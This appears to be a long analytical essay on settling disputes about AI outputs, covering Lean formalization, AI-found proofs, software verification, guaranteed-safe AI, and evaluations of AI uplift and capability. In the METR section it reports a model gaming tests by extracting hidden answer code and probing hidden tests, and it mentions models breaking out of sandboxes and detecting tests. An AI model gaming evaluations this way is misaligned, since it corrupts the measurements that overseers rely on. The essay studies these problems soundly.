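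The project plans to restate the remaining points so that someone can translate them into Lean, and to keep talking to Mochizuki. In August, Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reported that most specialists still regard the conjecture as open. It also reported that Benjamin Collas, a mathematician in Kyoto, is organizing an international research year for 2027 and 2028, partly to get people working together on related geometry outside the disputed theory. Mochizuki expects a workshop on IUT in the spring of 2028, where formalizing the theory will be a main topic.

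### What would count for or against the proof

The possible results would settle different things:

| Result | What would follow |
|---|---|
| A Lean proof of the abc conjecture that uses only the standard axioms | The conjecture is true, whoever's ideas the proof uses |
| A Lean proof of (9-1), with definitions that Mochizuki and LANA both accept | The obstacle LANA found is gone, but somebody must still check Theorem 3.11 and the rest |
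| A Lean proof that (9-1) is false | LANA's reconstruction fails, but Mochizuki could reply that his own argument does not need (9-1) |
| A Lean disproof of the abc conjecture | Mochizuki's proof is wrong |
| Another serious attempt that ends without a proof | Some evidence against the proof, stronger if Mochizuki's group took part |

Someone might also prove the abc conjecture by an unrelated method, perhaps with an AI system. This would settle the conjecture without showing whether Mochizuki proved it in 2012.

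The easiest useful step would be to ask Mochizuki, before anyone attempts (9-1), whether his argument needs it in the form that LANA gives. If he says yes, a disproof would count against his argument. Otherwise, mathematicians can ask him which condition he uses instead. Scholze's public challenge served a similar purpose for the Liquid Tensor Experiment, because in it he stated in advance which theorem he wanted checked.

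Chow suggested that offering several million dollars for a formal proof might eventually end the dispute, because either somebody would produce one or the failure to do so would persuade even non-mathematicians. The same money would fund much more formalization now than when he wrote, but it still could not make the two sides agree on the definitions.

### Which Navier–Stokes question OpenAI answered

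The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that it can.

An internal OpenAI model found the proof, with about 10,000 agents working at once in the successful group. They finished about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents and produced roughly 130 billion output tokens on this problem. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalize and verify the proof in Lean. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

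The flow is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin strand. Its core shrinks and speeds up, but its total energy stays finite. The terms in the equations grow very large but almost cancel, so a smooth external force is enough to drive the process.

There is little doubt about the proof's logic. Leonardo de Moura says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that members of the Lean community ran the proof through checkers they had built, and that it passed. But people must compare the Lean statement with the official problem, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out.

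The definition of the force in the Lean statement needs particular care. If the statement required the force to be smooth only until the moment of breakdown, the theorem would be almost trivial, because it is easy to write down a flow whose speed becomes infinite and then work out the force the equations require to produce it. That force usually becomes infinite too, whereas OpenAI's announced result requires a force that stays smooth throughout.

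The official problem accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Under A and B, a flow with no external force always stays smooth, in unlimited space or in a space that repeats at regular intervals. Under C and D, some smooth starting flow and some smooth force lead to a breakdown in the same two settings. OpenAI says it has proved C and D for a fluid that starts at rest. If the Lean statement matches the official one, this answers the Clay Institute's question as written. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description, told Quanta Magazine he was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

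Even so, de Moura's interviewer noted that mathematicians were debating whether the proof answers the original question. Statements A and C could both be true, because only C allows a force. A viscous fluid might always stay smooth on its own but break down under a carefully designed force. Whether it always stays smooth without a force is still unknown. OpenAI's agents did find a breakdown without a force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids with no viscosity.

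### The dispute over credit

Late on the evening before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released proofs of breakdown for several related equations, including the Euler equations with a smooth force. They had used AI models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Both teams drew on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. As Quanta Magazine explains, the method adds up an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved flow with a smooth force. The combined flow breaks down, but the combined force may not be smooth. The remaining task was to keep that force smooth.

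Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned to spend longer on their write-up, but brought the release forward after word of their progress reached OpenAI. Buckmaster also raised the possibility that OpenAI's models had benefited from the work he and Alpöge did with its products, but he did not claim to know that they had.

OpenAI confirms that it began work on 1 September after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and that it later connected the rumour with Buckmaster and Alpöge. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before the public release, or that anyone accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It considers it unlikely, but "cannot rule out", that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. It notes that the proofs differ significantly and that its own Euler result involves no force. It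 credits the pair with priority on the forced Euler result, says it offered them a joint release and a look at its prompts, and does not intend to claim the prize.

Both sides therefore agree that the rumour prompted OpenAI's effort, but it is less clear whether the rumour influenced the method. OpenAI says it gave all four versions of the problem to different groups of agents, which would explain why some agents worked on the forced versions without any tip. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. The differences between the proofs are evidence against direct copying, but a model can learn a strategy from one proof and use it in another.

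Lean can't help with any of this, because a formal proof doesn't record where its ideas came from. Dated prompts, agents' logs and training records could settle much of the question, and OpenAI holds most of them. Giving an outside auditor access to those records would help more than running a proof checker again.

People on both sides acknowledge the debt to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Fefferman called them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. Córdoba told Scientific American, "We're a little bit in shock." The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper names OpenAI as its author but acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced it together.

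### Proof without understanding

The race also affected the quality of the explanations. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a Lean-verified proof for the Euler equations by 22 August. Buckmaster described the first AI-written proof he received as "the most horrendous I have ever read". When the two had to publish early, he apologized that one of the papers could "only be described as AI slop".

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis came out that November with even less explanation, and he admits he has not mastered parts of it. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he said a printed version would be far too long for any human to check.

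Michael Rubinstein has started writing a human-readable version of the proof, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. His guide had reached 265 pages by 22 November, two days after the proof appeared. It deduces the Riemann Hypothesis from two estimates and one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes. It proves the estimates from published theorems and reduces the inequality to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, but proves none of these hypotheses outright. It works out only the simplest case of the construction in full.

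Rubinstein is in effect writing a blueprint after the formal proof instead of before it, and he still needs a readable argument for each hypothesis. A mistake in the guide would not invalidate the theorem, which Lean has already checked, but readers who want to know why the theorem is true will have to wait for those arguments.

Some mathematicians think an unexplained proof achieves little. One commenter under *Navier-Stokes and Lean* wrote that the AI had solved the problem but "did not advance the science". When somebody asked whether Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, had advanced science or only solved a problem, another reader replied that he had introduced techniques that others went on to use. This argument is strong because the methods people invent to prove a famous conjecture often matter more than the conjecture itself, and nobody can reuse a method they can't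 find in millions of lines of code.

But some theorems are valuable even if nobody understands the proof. Number theorists have published many results that assume the Riemann Hypothesis, and a valid proof removes that assumption from all of them. Much less depends on whether a forced fluid can develop a singularity, and Quanta Magazine notes that such singularities have no immediate practical consequences, since real fluids consist of molecules. People wanted that proof mainly to learn how a singularity forms. OpenAI did supply a written proof and a description of the vortex, so the Riemann proof is less well explained, though knowing that its theorem is true is worth more.

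Checking a proof first also saves effort. De Moura told Superinteressante that when people write to Terence Tao claiming to have proved a conjecture, he tells them to check it in Lean first. In the abc dispute, where there has been no such check, Mochizuki complains of a vicious circle in which people won't study IUT seriously until they are confident that it is correct, but can't become confident without studying it. Fourteen years of papers, lectures and workshops have not broken the circle. A complete formal proof would break it by giving people a good reason to study the theory.

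It therefore makes sense to accept a properly checked theorem before anyone can explain it, but the explanation may not follow by itself. Scholze learned why his proof worked while other people formalized it, but he had written the argument and was answering their questions every day. With an AI-written proof, somebody has to reconstruct the ideas afterwards, when most of the credit has already gone to whoever released the code. Journals and prize committees could help by treating a readable proof of a formally verified theorem as a substantial result. For the Riemann Hypothesis, this work could start with Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses.

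## Disputed AI outputs that can be stated formally

The disputes over Mochizuki's proof and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result each mixed a mathematical question with others that a proof assistant cannot resolve. Disputes about AI outputs often mix questions this way, so it helps to separate them before paying for a formal proof.

### Sorting a disputed claim

Suppose an AI coding agent writes the program that controls access to a hospital's records. The developer says the records are safe, and a reviewer doubts it. They can sort out their disagreement in four steps:

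1. Write down the claim. "Safe" is too vague to prove, so the developer settles on something narrower: nobody outside a patient's care team can open that patient's record.
2. Ask whether both sides accept one formal statement of it. Here it might be that for every user u, record r and time t, if the program lets u open r at t, then u is on r's care team at t. The reviewer may object that a doctor in the emergency room should get in too. That is a disagreement about what the hospital ought to allow, and they have to settle it before a proof can help.
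3. List every assumption about the world that the claim needs. The care-team lists must be up to date, the person logged in as u must really be u, and nobody can reach the database by another route.
4. Formalize only what remains, which is that the program follows the rule whatever the lists contain.

The third step alone may settle the dispute. If the hospital updates its lists once a week, the reviewer was right to worry even if the program has no bugs.

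When OpenAI released ten mathematical results in August 2026, it claimed that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A Lean proof can show that the ten theorems are true, but checking the claim about the previous decade requires reading the literature.

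### What the 722 manuscripts support

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. By late November about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

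A family can include Lean code without a formal proof of its main result. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) surveyed 38 families chosen for the prominence of their problems. Xie recorded a formalization of the main result in 19 of them, two after only a partial inspection. Five more had Lean proofs only of companion results. For the Mahler conjectures, which concern the volumes of convex shapes, the manuscript claims both the symmetric and the general case, but the Lean proof covers only the symmetric one. Xie did not compile any of the code, and OpenAI's own catalogue lists the formalizations' review status as "unchecked".

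What a reader may conclude depends on what came with the manuscript:

| What OpenAI released | What a reader may conclude | What still needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| A Lean proof of the main result | The formal statement is true, once the proof has passed the four checks on a finished formal proof | Whether the written argument also works, if the reader wants to use it |
| A Lean proof of a special case or companion result | That part is true, after the same checks | The rest of the main result, as if there were no Lean proof |
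| Only a written proof | The model has proposed an argument | Every step, and any other manuscript on which the proof relies |

Within a day, it was clear that other manuscripts needed checking. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised 14 others, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims. These are only the errors found quickly. Andrew Sutherland, who later checked the Riemann Hypothesis proof, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the majority that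 have no Lean proof.

Sutherland has also asked OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. These failures strongly affect how much a reader should trust a result that has only a written proof, but not one that has a Lean proof. Suppose the model correctly solves 300 of 4,000 problems and writes a wrong but convincing proof for 5% of the other 3,700. A reader would then face 485 convincing proofs, of which 185, or 38%, are wrong. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's own checks would presumably remove some of the wrong proofs, but outsiders can't make a better estimate without knowing what the failures looked like.

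Additional AI review can catch errors, but it can also miss them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, an AI system for refereeing papers. In each of eleven OpenAI preprints, OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake that OpenAI's internal review had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions survived revision, much as the Kepler proof survived the errors that Hales's team found. This account comes from OSVerify's developers, who have an interest in the result. They also describe an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture in representation theory. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof after OSVerify found a major error. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof.

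### When the Lean proof and the paper differ

A Lean proof of a theorem doesn't show that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a proof that wrongly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the expression is 1 but the product is −1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A reader who saw only that the Lean code compiled might conclude that the flawed proof was correct.

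They attribute this to how the AI system works. It revises its Lean code until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem, and it is not rewarded for keeping the original argument. If that argument is wrong, the system has to find another to succeed.

Bastounis and his co-authors found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function in terms of m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code is weaker, because it needs m + 5 derivatives, and it uses a different calculation. A second estimate, concerning pressure, has a different bound and a substantially different proof. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found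 two distinct proofs.

So a mathematician can safely cite the main theorem if its formal statement is right, but should check the paper's lemmas before using them. This matters because readers often want the lemmas more than the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, even harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop), which no program can solve. Their result rules out an automatic translator that works perfectly on every text. People can still compare one lemma with its Lean version, although the authors found that work delicate and slow.

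The October release has some independent confirmation. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compiled 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects against a single version of Mathlib. Aryal's aim was to measure the proofs, so this is evidence that the code compiles, but not that the formal statements match the announced results. Aryal also found that 40% of OpenAI's proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib. Mathematicians state intermediate claims partly so that they can reuse them, but many of OpenAI's were apparently not reused.

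A rival company's work also confirmed the result in one of the October manuscripts, which claims that the zeta function and Dirichlet L-functions have no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The proof that Alpöge and Claude released in November shows that all the relevant zeros have real part ½, which implies the weaker claim. Readers can therefore accept the theorem in OpenAI's manuscript based on the November checks, but they still don't know whether the manuscript's own argument is correct.

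### Proving that a program meets its specification

Software suits the sorting procedure well because a program is already a formal object. People have to add a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. They can then prove that the program meets it for every possible input.

In February 2026 a general-purpose AI system translated zlib, a compression library written in C, into Lean. It then proved that the translation meets its specification, which is that decompressing compressed data succeeds and returns exactly the original data. The formal statement, which de Moura gives in full, covers every compression setting and any input shorter than 1024³ bytes, or one gigabyte.

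Testing could never establish this, since there are 256¹⁰⁰ different files of 100 bytes alone. A much simpler compressor shows how a proof can cover every file. It replaces each run of equal letters with the letter and a count, so AAAB becomes A3 B1, and its decompressor writes each letter that many times. An empty text comes back empty. Suppose some text comes back intact, and a letter is then added to the front. If the letter matches the first run, the compressor adds 1 to that run's count and the decompressor writes one more copy. Otherwise, the compressor starts a new run with a count of 1 and the decompressor writes the letter once. Either way the longer text comes back intact, so by induction every text does. The methods in zlib are more sophisticated and need many more lemmas, but Lean checks them in the same way.

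The theorem does not show that files get smaller, since a compressor and decompressor that both returned every file unchanged would satisfy it. It also doesn't show that other programs can read the compressed files or that the decompressor safely handles a damaged one. The Lean version passed the library's test suite, which may give some evidence on these points. The proof applies to the Lean translation, not to the C code that people already run.

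Engineers have two main ways to connect a proof with the code in use. Amazon's Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what, has a model in Lean and a production version in Rust. Its team proved theorems about the model, including that a rule forbidding access always overrides one permitting it. De Moura says the team compares the two versions with about 100 million random tests every night. The tests could still miss a mismatch. Microsoft instead translates the Rust code of SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, into Lean and proves theorems about the translation. This avoids maintaining a separate model, but users have to trust the translator.

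### What verification costs

De Moura has estimated that verifying a program traditionally takes about ten times as much work as writing it. The operating-system kernel seL4 roughly fits this estimate. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that its design and code took about 2.2 work years and its proof about 20. Nine of those 20 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, so the proof work specific to seL4 was about five times the work of designing and coding it.

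The best recent figures are much lower. Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. A borrow checker rejects programs that might use data unsafely. De Moura reports that the work took 27 working days and produced 39,000 lines of Lean, and that it would have taken an estimated five to six months without AI. At 21 working days a month, that makes it four or five times as fast, although the time without AI is a guess because nobody did the work that way. In another experiment, ten AI agents built a small programming language in a weekend and proved 52 theorems about it. De Moura wrote none of the code.

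None of these figures can be compared directly with the ten-to-one ratio, because they leave out the cost of writing the program. AI has made that cheaper too, so even if verification has become far cheaper, it could still cost several times as much as writing the program.

People still do much of the remaining work. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) describe verifying cryptographic code used with Ethereum. AI provers were good at routine steps, such as splitting a proof into cases and simple arithmetic. The engineers still had to choose the specifications and find the loop invariants, which are facts that stay true each time a program repeats a block of code. Klaus et al. acknowledge that their evidence is thin, with only two theorems and some informal experiments.

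### Errors move into the specification

Those two theorems also show how much depends on the choice of specification. They concern a function that sets how far a problem shrinks in each round of a cryptographic check. One theorem shows that the function never exceeds a fixed maximum, and the other that it never goes past the final target. A function that always returned zero would satisfy both, but the problem would never shrink. The second theorem, as printed, also covers only the case in which no further input is waiting, although reading the code shows that the same limit holds in the other case.

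One remedy is to use a simple program as the specification for a complicated one. De Moura wrote a three-line program that applies a function to every item in a tree of data. He asked an AI system for a version that would not run out of memory on deep trees, along with a proof that it always gives the same result as the original. The system wrote 70 lines of code and proof. To know what those lines compute, a reader needs to understand only the original three. But this works only when somebody can write a simple version that is obviously right, and any mistake in that version carries over to the final program.

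Two AI benchmarks give some idea of how often tests and answer keys are wrong. SWE-bench Verified uses hidden tests to grade AI systems' solutions to 500 real programming problems. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that its models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests, which rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the whole set. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Epoch addressed errors in 42% of the problems when it revised the collection in June 2026.

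These percentages do not predict how many formal specifications are wrong, because they do not come from formal proofs. OpenAI also picked problems that models tended to fail, which turns up more faulty tests than a random sample would. But a formal proof checker, too, enforces whatever standard people give it, and experts who write such standards carefully can still get many of them wrong.

But people tend to notice errors like those in SWE-bench. If a test rejects correct solutions, strong models keep failing and somebody eventually asks why. A formal specification that is too strict is exposed in a similar way, because nobody can complete the proof. One that is too weak can go unnoticed, because Lean accepts the proof. AI provers make this worse, because they may find the easy proof that a weak specification allows before anyone realizes it is easy. A simple precaution is to write a deliberately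 useless program, like the compressor that changes nothing, and check whether it meets the specification.

### Mathematical guarantees for AI systems

Some researchers want to go further and prove that an AI system will not cause serious harm. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that this is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues developed the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three components:

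- A world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable.
- A verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or a bound on the probability that it fails.

Tests can't rule out failures in situations that nobody tried, and a capable system might behave differently when it recognizes a test. A proof covers every situation that the world model allows, and people can rely on it without trusting the AI system or understanding its inner workings. A gatekeeper program could check the safety proof for each action and block any action without a valid one, just as HOL Light checked certificates from linear-programming software that the Flyspeck team did not need to trust.

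AI agents have now formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, which weakens the objection one could make in 2024 that such formal proofs took too much work to be practical.

The main objection is that a proof's assumptions may not hold in practice. Suppose a warehouse robot must stop before it hits a person standing still. It travels at 2 metres per second, takes 0.25 seconds to react, and brakes at 2 metres per second squared on a dry floor. It covers 0.5 metres before braking and 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre while braking, so it needs 1.5 metres. If its sensors detect people 2 metres away, one can prove that it always stops in time, assuming the floor is dry. On a wet floor it might brake at only 0.8 metres per second squared. It would then need 3 metres and hit the person, even though the proof contains no error.

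The definition of harm can fail too. This one covers only people who are standing still. A robot that blocked a fire exit would also satisfy it, as long as it never touched anybody.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the AI threats that people worry about most involve physical and social processes too complex to model in the necessary detail. He adds that even with a good model, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. Computers also sometimes depart from the models that proofs assume. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads one row of memory so often that bits in a neighbouring row flip, so any proof that assumes memory keeps what the program stored there no longer applies.

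Supporters accept that a proof can't establish its own assumptions, but they suggest several ways to deal with this. One is to assume the worst conditions. If the engineers assume that the floor is always wet and limit the robot to 1.6 metres per second, the guarantee that it can stop within 2 metres holds on both wet and dry floors, though this makes the robot slower. Another is to monitor the assumptions while the system runs. The robot can measure how well it brakes and slow to a very low speed when its braking is worse than the proof requires.

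A third reply is to admit uncertainty about the model. Bengio and colleagues explored this in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Roughly, a guardrail considers many theories of how the world works and judges an action by the highest risk that any plausible theory gives it. Suppose one theory has a 90% chance of being right and gives a 0.1% risk of harm, a second has a 9% chance and gives a 2% risk, and a third has a 1% chance and gives a 50% risk. The average risk is about 0.8%. A guardrail that ignores theories with less than a 5% chance would use 2%, while one that includes the third theory would use 50% and probably block the action. This protects against relying on a single theory, but somebody has to choose the cutoff, and the protection may fail if the truth is not among the theories considered.

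These replies work well for the robot because engineers can measure friction, and the harm is a collision, which everyone can recognize. They work much less well for a general-purpose assistant that answers questions from millions of people. Its effects depend on what those people do with the answers, and nobody has a model of their behavior that both a developer and a critic would accept. Choosing a pessimistic model doesn't make the guarantee workable either, since almost any useful answer could contribute to some harm if the model is pessimistic enough.

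Narrowing a claim can make it easier to state formally. For example, one could prove that a DNA synthesizer never makes a sequence on a prohibited list. That proof would not be evidence that every sequence missing from the list is harmless, which is a question for biologists.

The proposal is therefore most promising for restricted systems with a few measurable assumptions, and evidence from 2026 that proofs have become cheaper strengthens the case for using it there. A buyer who is offered a "provably safe" AI system should ask for the formal statement and the full list of assumptions. If the proof assumes that nobody will misuse the system's answers, it leaves out much of what the buyer is likely to worry about.

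## Disputed AI outputs that need evidence from the world

Formalization helps with a disputed AI output only if a mathematical question remains after the two sides clarify the claim. Often none remains, and people may instead disagree about how an AI system affects its users, how to score its work, or whether that work is any good. A proof assistant cannot check any of these.

More effort may still help. Flyspeck took about 20 work years, or 40,000 hours at 2,000 hours a year. That much labour could go into trials, tests or expert reviews, but how much it would settle depends on what the dispute is about.

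### Whether AI models help novices in a laboratory

AI models do well on written biology tests, which raises the worry that they could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. But written tests don't measure hands-on skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized controlled trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory tasks. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks. Of these, 77 had access to AI models and the internet, and 76 had access to the internet only.

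The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about 76% of the time.

Other results were better for the models. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 stages the team tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might reduce the success rate by about a quarter or more than double it.

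People who think the models are harmless can therefore cite the main outcome, while people who are worried can cite the upper end of the interval. The trial was too small to show who is right. The team had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference that would have required about 75 people in each group to detect. The tasks were much harder than expected, and the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

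A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group to detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.066 and p₂ is 0.132. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. The term in square brackets measures the chance variation in the two success rates, and the denominator is the square of the difference between them. The result is 7.84 × 0.1762 / 0.004356, or just over 317, so the trial would need 318 people in each group and 636 in all. A test for improvement only, like the one Hong and colleagues used, would need about 250 in each group.

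Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours. A trial with 636 people would take about 99,000 hours of participants' time, or 50 work years, not counting staff and the laboratory. Flyspeck's 40,000 hours would cover 256 participants. With 128 in each group, the trial would have about a 43% chance of detecting a doubling.

An easier task would make the trial much cheaper. If 30% of the internet group could finish, 40 people in each group would be enough to detect a doubling to 60%. But an easier task is less like the work people are worried about.

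Spending more narrows the interval, but the result still applies only to the models, people and tasks in the trial. The participants, mostly undergraduates, were recruited around Boston and had a four-hour lesson in using AI models. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. The models were the best available in mid-2025, with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models before the trial ended in August, and the results came out the following February. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

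Even so, a trial is much better evidence than opinion. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The participants were not reliable judges either. Over the weeks, those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with it became less convinced that it did.

### How to count cheating

METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimates the length of the tasks each model can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In June, METR (2026) published three very different estimates of this horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all from the same test runs.

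They differ because the model often cheated, more than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In others it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. The estimate depends on what METR does with these runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
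|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a model attempts an eight-hour task ten times. It solves the task honestly four times, cheats three times and fails three times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if cheating counts as success, and 57% (4 out of 7) if the cheating runs are left out. The first rule puts the model below the 50% line for eight-hour tasks, and the other two put it above. METR fits a curve through the results for more than a hundred tasks, and its choice of rule shifts the whole curve.

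More checking can show which runs involved cheating. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that software and staff flag suspicious runs, several people then review them, and a full evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. But the three estimates would still differ even if the reviewers agreed about every run. People who argue over the estimates disagree about what counts as completing a task, much as the two sides of the abc dispute disagree about definitions.

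Each rule suits a different purpose. A company that wants to delegate long programming jobs should count cheating as failure, because those runs won't produce usable work. Someone testing whether a model could break out of a restricted system has more reason to count a successful exploit as a sign of ability. Leaving the runs out makes sense if the model would have done about as well on them as on the rest, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

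METR bases most task lengths on the time that skilled people take to finish them. Flyspeck's 40,000 hours would cover 400 attempts at 100-hour tasks. These attempts would help METR estimate lengths above 16 hours, which it calls unreliable with its current tasks. They would also narrow the intervals around its estimates, but METR would still have to choose a rule.

Removing the loopholes and rerunning the tests might be more useful, because it would show what the model can do when it can't cheat in the ways METR already knows about. The model could still find new ways to cheat, and METR thinks the wording of the instructions also affects how often a model cheats. Models are getting better at noticing tests, too. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models said more often than any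 other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict what they will do in ordinary use.

METR did not consider any of its three estimates robust. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That seems a sensible way to reach a practical conclusion without settling the scoring rule, although a critic could object that OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores.

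### Whether Mythos 5 crossed a threshold

Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company also judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons.

These two statements are compatible. A model crosses CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could speed up expert teams and improve their chances, but could not replace most kinds of top expertise. It placed the model "near the border" and called the judgment much less clear than for earlier models.

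The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold came from an exercise with a beneficial goal, protecting a crop from a hypothetical disease. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with someone skilled at using AI models. After 16 hours, two of the three non-specialist teams had produced better plans than any specialist team. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

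Six teams are too few to show much, since if specialists and non-specialists were equally good, non-specialists would take the top two places one time in five by chance. All six teams used Mythos 5, so the exercise doesn't show how big the specialists' advantage would have been without it. The figures for working days are the graders' guesses, because nobody did the same work without AI.

However, reviewers found that the model rarely produced ideas they considered new. The model also went ahead with plans after identifying flaws in them. Anthropic says it could not test whether any of the biological designs would work.

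Flyspeck's 40,000 hours would be enough for 1,250 two-person teams to spend 16 hours each on such an exercise. With that many teams, Anthropic could learn a lot about how non-specialists with AI compare with ordinary specialists. But it could not recruit hundreds of world-leading specialists, because only a few people have the expertise that the threshold concerns. The most direct test would be to develop a weapon, which nobody should do. A harmless substitute, such as growing crops according to the teams' plans, would take months, and Anthropic had already assessed two successors to Mythos 5 by November.

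In September Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, and in November it said the same of Mythos 5.2. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the November decision but calls such borderline assessments "a function of vibes" and wants to know what result would have led to a different decision.

The exercise results don't supply a natural cutoff. Graders estimated that the reports from teams using Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without AI. That is more than the 8.4 days for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, but far less than the June average of 72.5 days for the older Mythos 5. The exercises set different problems, so these numbers aren't directly comparable. Most participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model, but the laboratory trial gives some reason to be wary of people's guesses about how they would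 have done under other conditions.

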